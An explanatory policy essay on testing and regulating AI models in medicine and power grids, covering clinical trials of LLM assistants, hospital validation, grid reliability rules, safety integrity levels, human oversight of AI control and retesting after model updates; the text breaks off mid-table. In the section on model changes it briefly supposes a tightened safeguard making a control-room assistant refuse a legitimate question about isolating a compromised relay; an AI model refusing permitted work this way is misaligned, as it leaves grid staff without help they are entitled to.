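European medical device law relies even more on what the maker says, because it defines a product's intended purpose by the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. A developer that keeps medical claims out of all of these has a good chance of falling outside the law.

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body under medical device law. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices start in August 2028, the maker will have to satisfy both laws, for example by showing clinical benefit under device law and documenting training data and human oversight under the AI Act. Guidance that European officials published in June 2025 lets makers combine the paperwork and the assessment. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk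 rules should no longer apply directly to devices.

Device makers complain, with some reason, that device law and the AI Act duplicate each other. But a chatbot that falls outside device law usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules too, except for a few uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to work through these problems with real products. It chose five technologies for the pilot, including a Philips product that used generative AI to write the conclusions of radiology reports and another that monitored AI tools across several hospitals. A second group of seven, chosen in 2025, included an AI note-taker. Companies, officials and health service staff look together for evidence that would satisfy the regulator, for example that invented statements in a summary can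 be detected. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. The programme is a sensible way to write better rules, but twelve products are a small sample of what hospitals are buying.

### Doing well on the case and failing the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) is the clearest test of whether a model's medical knowledge helps the people who use it. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the likely conditions and on how urgently the person should seek care. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

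| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people who used a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. The control group named a condition about 47% of the time, and the model users did so less often.

The transcripts show that many people left out important symptoms and often got no questions about them from the models. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, but usually among others, and people often picked the wrong one. So the success rate fell from 95% to about 70% during the conversation, and then to about a third when people gave their answers. In two conversations, people described nearly the same brain bleed, but one got advice to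 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the people with a model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results poorly predicted how people would do. This is a problem for evaluators because testing with simulated patients costs less.

The study is limited because its participants were only pretending to be ill, whereas someone with a real headache can answer questions about it that the scenario doesn't cover. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. A higher exam score would not show that they do, but anyone could test this by repeating the experiment with a current model. The study's result supports the suggestion in the FDA's discussion paper, reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative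 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that products for patients may need tighter controls than products for clinicians.

### Trials with doctors

Doctors do better with these models than the public does, though not always. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using ordinary references, but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

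The gain depends on the model being right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with a model's advice. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice, even though all of them had been trained to use AI critically. A safety argument that relies on doctors to catch a model's mistakes needs a measurement like this one.

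The best evidence from working clinics is favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A tool built on GPT-4o checked the clinicians' notes during the visit and interrupted only when it detected a likely problem. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

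OpenAI helped to run the study. The reduction in documented errors did not clearly make patients healthier. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group later reported feeling no better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda also had to coach its clinicians before they acted on enough of the warnings, so a hospital that bought the same software without the coaching might not get the same benefit.

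*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI note-taking products or to neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors reported occasional significant mistakes in the notes, often omissions. Two products that do the same job can therefore perform differently in the same hospital, so approval of one is little evidence about the other.

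Single-purpose AI has stronger evidence. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which published its final results in January 2026, more than 105,000 women had breast screening, with or without AI support for the radiologists. Cancers that appear between screenings are a good sign of what screening missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did at least as well, and its radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Researchers could run this trial because the software had one job and they could count the cancers afterwards. But it took years, and most general-purpose models would have left the market before it finished.

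### Why a result from one hospital may not hold in the next

A tool that works at one hospital can fail at another. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested software that hundreds of American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At Michigan's university hospital, the software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, and its accuracy was well below what its maker had reported.

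Even a tool that is equally accurate everywhere can be useful in one place and a nuisance in another. Suppose it detects 90% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist hospital where one patient in ten has the disease, half of its alerts are right:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

In a district hospital where one patient in a hundred has it, about 8% are right:

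(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

Staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one will soon stop checking them. General-purpose models add differences between sites, because each hospital connects them to its own records, writes its own instructions and uses its own abbreviations.

Each hospital has good reason to test AI tools itself, but many cannot. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias, and richer hospitals were more likely to have done so. Small hospitals also have too few cases for a reliable test. If a hospital sees 20 patients a year with a condition and the tool detects all 20, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a tool that misses one in seven.

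Privacy law makes it hard to borrow cases from elsewhere. American hospitals generally need a patient's permission, a suitable contract or a legal exception before they share identifiable records. Free text is difficult to anonymise because details such as the mayor's car accident might identify a patient even without a name. Researchers often use the public collections of anonymous records, so a model may have been trained on them. Developers of consumer chatbots face fewer limits on using their users' conversations, because the main health privacy law covers providers and insurers but not a company like OpenAI. However, these developers seldom find out what was wrong with the patient, and the hospitals that do find out can't easily share it.

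It is also unclear who pays when an AI tool harms a patient. The patient might sue the doctor who followed bad advice, the hospital that installed the tool, the company that built it or the developer of the underlying model. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October, groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how generative AI devices perform. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. Holding makers responsible is fair for faults in the product, but a maker can't see that a hospital has connected its tool to the wrong medication list.

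A new EU directive makes liability somewhat clearer for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence, and component makers can be liable too. In America, uncertainty about liability gives everyone a reason not to examine the tools too closely, because a hospital that measures a tool's errors creates evidence that it knew about them.

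### National laboratories or local checks?

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah et al., 2024) proposed that shared laboratories test medical AI on data from many hospitals and publish the results. A rural hospital could then read those results instead of hiring statisticians. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, set out to certify such laboratories.

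Critics objected that the large hospitals and technology companies behind the coalition would be judging their smaller competitors. In October 2025 the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from the coalition, and no national network is operating.

The other objection is that a laboratory tests the wrong thing. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef et al., 2023) argues that good results on other hospitals' patients, or in earlier years, don't show that a tool will work at a given hospital now. Michigan found the problem with the sepsis software by checking its own patients, which supports this argument.

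Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both papers, and the two ideas are compatible. Local checks probably do more to protect patients, because they cover the product, the records and the staff together. But telling a hospital with no data scientist to validate its own AI is a weak policy. A laboratory could write the test and send it to the hospital, which would run it on its own computers and return only the totals. The records would stay in the hospital, and the hospital would not need to design the test.

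Pooling those totals would also help when each hospital has few cases. Fifty hospitals with 20 cases each have 1,000 in total, and if the tool detected every one, it would be unlikely to miss more than about three in a thousand. The laboratory would still have to check each hospital separately, because the pooled detection rate would be 99% even if the tool missed half the cases at one hospital and none at the other 49.

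## Why is it hard to apply such a regime in energy?

Testers have even fewer bad outcomes to learn from in a power grid than in a small hospital, and nobody can safely cause more. Some grid equipment has to act within a tenth of a second, and some is decades old. The binding rules apply mainly to utilities, not to the companies that train AI models.

### How a grid stays up

A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In North America, generators turn in step at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). If a power station fails, the other machines give up some of the energy of their rotation and slow down. At first, the frequency falls by

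60 × *P*/(2*E*) hertz per second,

where *P* is the lost power in megawatts and *E* is the energy in the spinning machines in megawatt-seconds. Suppose a small grid with 40,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a 1,000-megawatt station. The frequency starts to fall by 0.75 hertz per second. If automatic switches begin cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, other power stations and batteries have less than a second to slow the fall. Bigger grids have more time, but on any grid the first response has to be automatic.

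Grid companies also follow the "N-1" rule, which says that losing any one major component must not cause a collapse. Say three lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 500. Each normally carries 300, and if one fails, the other two carry 450 each. Suppose an AI assistant recommends switching one line off for an hour of maintenance. The other two still carry 450 each, so nothing looks wrong. But if one of them failed, the last line would have to carry all 900 megawatts. It would overheat and disconnect, and the city would lose power. To follow the rule, the company should start a power station inside the city before switching the line off.

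Suppose an AI model recommends a change that leaves the grid, for one hour, unable to survive the failure of either of two lines. This bad advice would usually do no harm. If each line fails about once a year, the chance that one of them fails during that hour is about 1 in 4,400. A company could follow the same advice thousands of times without a blackout. Testers therefore have to check whether each recommendation leaves the grid able to survive the next failure, instead of counting blackouts.

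Software that only informs people can still contribute to a disaster. On 14 August 2003, a bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and for more than an hour the staff didn't realise that their grid was failing. The blackout that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. According to the software's maker, General Electric, customers had run the program for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

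### From the office to the turbine

Energy companies already use AI in jobs that carry very different risks. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, staff search technical documents with a generative AI product from the start-up Atomic Canyon. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, announced in 2025 that it would use Google's AI tools to help process applications from new power stations. PJM's *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the technology's potential as enormous but states that progress is expected to take time.

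ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for forecasts and for tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot that uses generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages.

AI also controls some equipment directly. GE Vernova sells software that uses machine learning to adjust the fuel and flame temperature in gas turbines. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa let a system trained by reinforcement learning run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, after testing it in a simulator. Both are specialised systems, and no grid company appears to have announced letting a general-purpose model operate its equipment.

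| Use | Time to act | Example | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Hours or days | Document search at Diablo Canyon | Staff follow an out-of-date procedure |
| Forecasting | Minutes to days | Demand forecasts in Texas | Too little generation is ready |
| Advice to the control room | Usually minutes | Outage analysis in California | Staff leave the grid one failure from collapse |
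| Direct control | Milliseconds to minutes | Gas turbine tuning | Equipment acts before anyone can object |

The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies describe a similar division in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Companies typically use predictive machine learning close to the equipment and language models in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from the control systems.

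### Why operational technology resists the usual tests

Protective relays, which detect faults and open breakers, have to clear a serious fault on a high-voltage line in roughly a tenth of a second. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is useless for that job, however accurate it is, but it may be fast enough to advise staff who have ten minutes to adjust power flows. An evaluator therefore has to record how long the slowest answers take, because a good average is a poor guide to response times when the network is busy and everyone is asking at once.

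Utilities keep relays and controllers for decades. CISA warns that older equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes it hard to connect to AI. Two substations may also differ in ways that only the engineers who maintain them know, so a product that works at one may misread the signals at the other.

Utilities have no spare grid to experiment on. CISA recommends starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. A utility can feed simulated readings to a real controller on a bench, but it can't black out a region to test its AI assistant.

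Safety functions also have to behave predictably, but developers usually build some randomness into language models. They can turn most of it off so that the same question gets the same answer, which makes tests repeatable. The model can still be unpredictable in use, because the next alarm will have slightly different wording or readings, and those differences can change its answer.

### Safety integrity levels

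Engineers grade safety functions in power stations and factories under the IEC 61508 standard, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on how often it may fail when needed. For a function in constant use, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures allowed when needed | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean trials to reach the level's easiest target |
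|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule, at 95% confidence, to functions that act only when needed. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once in five years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, so it must meet SIL 3. Demonstrating that failure rate by trials alone would take 6,000 emergencies without a failure.

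An AI developer could run 6,000 tests overnight if it had that many realistic and varied emergencies to use. But test results alone are not enough for software to meet the standard. As in aviation, higher levels call for stricter methods of design and checking.

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions AI only as a way to correct faults. It takes no position on this use at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, where a designer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI into three groups: AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. A general-purpose model would be hard to place in any group but the last. The report describes options and imposes no requirements.

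CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information.

### Tests on grid and plant tasks

Published tests of general-purpose models on grid work mostly involve engineering studies, not live control rooms. In *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* (2025), Jia, Cui and Hug gave models 69 tasks that required setting up and running grid simulations in two programs. On their own, GPT-4o and o1-preview succeeded on fewer than 30% of the complex tasks. The researchers also built a system that looked up the programs' documentation and fed error messages back to the model. This system succeeded on 93% of the tasks in one program and 97% in the other.

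Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better unaided. But the gap in performance between the model alone and the finished system is a good reason to test the system. Some of the improvement also came from letting the model try again after an error, which is harmless in a simulation but may not be possible in a control room.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) had language models pass the calculations to ordinary engineering software, and reported correct solutions with every model tested. It used standard test networks that have appeared in textbooks and papers for decades, so the models may have seen them in training. The result is decent evidence that a model can operate the software, but weaker evidence that it would work on a utility's own network. NREL, a US national laboratory, has proposed a similar arrangement for control rooms called eGridGPT, in which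 a simulated copy of the grid checks the language model's suggestions.

In early 2026, AISI reported on a simulated seven-step attack on a plant's industrial control system, in which the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. Newer models are much better at hacking, so this result should not reassure utilities.

A simulator lets a company test rare events without waiting for them to happen. Suppose a region has ten serious disturbances a year. To show that an assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of them, the company would need to see it handle 300 without a mistake, which would take 30 years. In a simulator, the company could run all 300 in a week, with real staff at the desks if it had enough shifts. It could also check every recommendation against the N-1 rule.

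A grid simulator contains only the behaviour that engineers have put into it. In July 2024 a fault on a line in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Planners had not expected so many customers to disconnect together. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power in what European investigators called the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of excessive voltage. Testing an AI assistant on every earlier European blackout would not have covered this kind of failure.

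A "digital twin", a replica of the grid that a company keeps updated with live readings, fixes only part of this. Each test starts from the real state of the grid, so the twin is very useful for checking whether the next switching action is safe. But if it wrongly models how data centres or solar farms react to a fault, its results will be wrong even for today's grid.

### Who can require what

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces. These standards include 12 on cybersecurity that bind users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Selling a model to a utility doesn't put an AI developer in any of these groups. The utility has to manage the risks from its suppliers, but NERC can't inspect the developer's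 model or fine the developer for a bad update.

The cybersecurity standards cover a computer if its failure or misuse could affect reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A control-room assistant might qualify, but a tool that forecasts next month's demand would not. Covered systems are sorted into categories, with stricter rules for those that could affect more of the grid. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most operational technology on the grid now falls outside the two stricter categories. Companies that aren't registered with NERC also have remote access to much of the newer generating capacity.

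General-purpose models mostly run in the cloud, but NERC developed its standards around computers that utilities own and keep on site. The roadmap recommends giving high priority to a standard for outside cloud services, and notes that AI is one of the areas where cloud use is growing. Until that standard exists, a utility that wants a cloud-based assistant in its control room may find it hard to show that it complies.

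NERC and FERC have said less about the quality of AI advice. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, but white papers impose no duties. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) reports that attacks on AI tools ranked 18th among security risks in the industry survey behind the roadmap, seven places below drones. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger protections for the lowest-impact systems (FERC, 2026). Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff's audits that year also raised the issue of the access that AI tools have.

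Regulators have moved much faster on the electricity AI data centres use than on the use of AI models to help run the grid. In the spring of 2026, NERC told grid companies to take seven actions on data centres and similar loads, after seeing some cut their demand within seconds (ReliabilityFirst, 2026, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026*). In July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for these loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft covers loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). An AI company could therefore have to meet grid standards for the electricity its data centre uses, but not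 for the advice its model gives to a grid control room.

The guidance that does address such advice is voluntary. CISA tells utilities to stay able to run without the AI, to send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it, and to set thresholds at which they return to ordinary automation. It also recommends contracts that let the utility switch off AI features and require the supplier to warn of improper advice. A large utility might get those terms from a frontier developer, but a rural cooperative with a dozen staff probably couldn't.

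The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing a voluntary profile of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and rigorous testing. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons and grid stability systems with "verifiable performance guarantees". Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a general-purpose model, so the profile will be most useful if it explains what a utility should do without one. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December. *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (Ampyx Cyber) reports that the Department of Energy's cloud security profile, published on 1 December, is also voluntary.

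Nuclear regulators have more power, because a plant can't run without their licence. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles on AI. They advised matching the scrutiny of an AI system to its autonomy and to the consequences of its failure, and building on existing nuclear engineering practice. The principles aren't binding, but a regulator can turn them into questions that a plant has to answer. In the EU, the high-risk rules due in December 2027 will put duties on the makers of some grid products, but not on the makers of most tools that only give advice.

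### Should AI control equipment directly?

The first argument for a ban is speed. CISA warns that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before staff notice it, and recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved. Staff who rarely run the plant themselves also forget how to do it. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course, and want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive.

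Attackers are another reason for caution. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that companies should be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they add AI. He runs Dragos, which sells that kind of monitoring, but his argument has merit, because a utility that can't trace a command to its source won't know whether its AI agent or an intruder opened a breaker.

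People who favour gradual admission can answer that automatic controls already run the grid because people are too slow, and that ordinary equipment does some jobs badly. For example, a broken power line lying on dry ground may draw too little current for a normal relay to detect, yet still start a fire. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists neural networks that detect such faults among its emerging applications. If the neural network can only trigger a disconnection and never prevent one, a missed fault leaves the public no worse off than before, though a false alarm cuts off some customers. A blanket ban on AI control would rule out this use along with much riskier ones.

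Keeping a person in charge can also create a false sense of security. CIGRE, an association of grid engineers, has examined whether AI could help control-room staff who are overloaded with data. If those staff must approve 200 recommendations a shift, many will approve them without checking. Runtime assurance based on the N-1 rule might catch more mistakes than the staff would.

A utility could begin by having the AI make recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare them with what the staff did. It could then show the recommendations to staff, and later let the AI take small, reversible actions, such as charging a battery within fixed limits. The AI could run for months without facing a bad storm, so a regulator should base each step on the number of disturbances the AI has handled, in service and in simulators.

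The evidence supports keeping general-purpose models out of protective relays and emergency shutdowns for now. They are too slow for relays, nobody can show that they meet the safety level required for shutdowns, and ordinary equipment does both jobs well. The evidence doesn't justify a permanent ban on every kind of AI control, because the consequences of a mistake vary. A battery that charges at the wrong time costs money, but staff can correct it within minutes, whereas they would have no time to correct a mistaken order to disconnect a city's last power line.

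## What must be tested again when a model changes?

A utility that gives an AI assistant more freedom as its record grows assumes that the assistant will stay the same. It probably won't if it uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer may replace the model within months, and most of the utility's test results will then come from the old one.

### What can change, and who can see it

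| Change | Who makes it | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developer | A new name, if the product's maker passes it on |
| New safeguards | Developer | Often nothing until the answers change |
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | Developer, product maker or operator | Its own fine-tuning, and whatever the others disclose |
| Changed instructions or tools | Product maker or operator | Its own changes, and whatever the maker announces |
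| Withdrawal of an old version | Developer | Usually a published date |

Developers normally retire models on a published schedule, and customers must move to a successor or lose access. Access can also end suddenly despite a schedule, as it did for Fable 5 in June.

Changes to safeguards are harder to notice because the model's name can stay the same. If the developer tightens a filter against cyberattacks, for example, the control-room assistant may start refusing a legitimate question about how to isolate a compromised relay.

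A change to one product can also cause problems in another that has not changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one product estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the ward alarms. The maker of the first product recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second product now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and may become worse at detecting patients who are deteriorating. The hospital would need to test the two together, because each maker could truthfully report that its own product was working properly.

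### How much behaviour changes between versions

A new model can have a better average score than the old one and still do worse on many questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

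| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

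Sol's loss on following instructions shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Those differences might not matter to a person reading the answers, but if a utility's software reads the breaker number from a fixed place, a change of format could make it read the wrong number or none.

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so the shares would probably be smaller for routine questions. Still, a utility can't assume that its own important questions are unaffected.

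The size of the change also depends on how the operator uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that grade how well documents answer a search query. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got only 2.3% of the grades wrong that 3.7 Flash had got right. With another set, such losses were much higher in nearly every model family. An operator therefore can't rely on a figure that someone else measured with different instructions.

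It would help to know in advance which answers an update will make worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how far the two versions disagreed, on small open models. No sign worked best for every task or every update. Many of the signs require access to the model's internal workings, which developers of closed models don't give to customers. Sheng and Lu also sketched a system that sends the riskiest questions back to the old model, but this works only while the old model is still running.

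### Models change faster than regulators approve them

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone in July 2026, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. Xu and Wu finished collecting answers in mid-August, and three months later the newest model in their study was two flagship releases behind.

Capabilities are also growing quickly. METR reported in November that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks were mostly in software.

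Medical devices take longer than that to approve. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median review time of 162 days for the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, and 372 days for those with no older equivalent. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 2.8-fold during a 162-day review and more than tenfold during a 372-day one.

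Certifying a new aircraft takes years, and even an application to change an airliner's design stays valid for five years. Banks mostly validate their own models, under guidance such as SR 26-2, so those models have no comparable approval time. But a bank has to wait a year to compare a model's predictions of defaults over that year with the actual defaults.

This mismatch is most serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a finding that models can't do something may soon be out of date. It matters less for a control-room assistant, because the utility doesn't have to adopt every new model. But the developer may withdraw the old model before the utility has finished testing the replacement.

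### Aviation: major and minor changes

The American aviation rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other design changes are major, and the manufacturer has to show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules. If the change undermines the assumptions behind the original certificate, the manufacturer generally has to meet current rules rather than older ones. The FAA also considers earlier changes, which makes it harder to pass off a large redesign as a series of small ones.

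Engineers can identify the area affected by a new cargo door because they can trace which parts of the aircraft bear its load. Nobody can do this for a new version of a general-purpose model, where any answer might change. For the control-room assistant, a new model version would therefore be a major change that affects everything that depends on its answers, while a new screen layout might be minor.

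According to the FAA, an aircraft manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change is major or minor. An AI developer that calls an update "minor" may be underrating it, as Boeing underrated the expanded MCAS flight-control software, so operators need enough information to challenge the developer's classification.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device get some changes approved before making them. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the changes it intends, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan with the device application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the maker can then carry out the plan without applying again, but changes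 outside it may need a new application.

The company behind Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. The second version of the software also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, against 86.6%. These differences could be due to chance, but the company only had to show that the new version was not much worse. It also kept the old version for patients with no recorded lung capacity.

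Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise, and an operator could copy this method directly. But the plan's standard was lenient. It allowed any loss under ten percentage points, which is a lot for a product that detects fewer than half of the patients with the disease. Using the same patients repeatedly would also weaken the test, because a company could gradually fit its product to them.

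Few makers use these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The plans suit a company that designs its own updates, as Fibresolve's maker does. A firm whose product uses a hosted model can't describe the developer's next model in advance. It could describe a test that any replacement must pass, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended plan.

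### The EU: who becomes responsible for a change?

The EU's AI Act also lets makers plan for changes. A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules or alters the intended use. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, but the maker need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

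CERRE finds it unclear whether replacing a general-purpose model with a newer one counts as a substantial modification. The answer depends largely on how broadly the maker described future changes in the first assessment. Makers therefore have a reason to describe them broadly, and for infrastructure products no outside body has to check that description before sale.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a system, or turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system, takes on the maker's duties. Once the rules for infrastructure start in December 2027, a grid company that buys a general office assistant and uses it as a safety component would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

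For the underlying model, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a different test. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

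Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A utility fine-tunes the model, which has 100 billion weights, on manuals containing 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The utility would not become the provider of a new model, even if the fine-tuning had ruined the model's advice or removed its safeguards.

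The threshold reasonably spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for frontier developers, but it is not a good way to decide what needs testing. It also doesn't apply to updates by the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further development of a model by its original developer counts as part of the same model's life. The law may therefore treat two versions as one model even when a utility has to test them separately.

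### A utility loses its model after four months

Suppose the grid company has used its control-room assistant for four months when the developer replaces the hosted model inside it. The company's safety case relied on 10,000 clean trials of the assistant and on simulator sessions in which staff caught all 300 mistakes the company had planted.

| Evidence | Who should provide it | After the replacement |
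|---|---|---|
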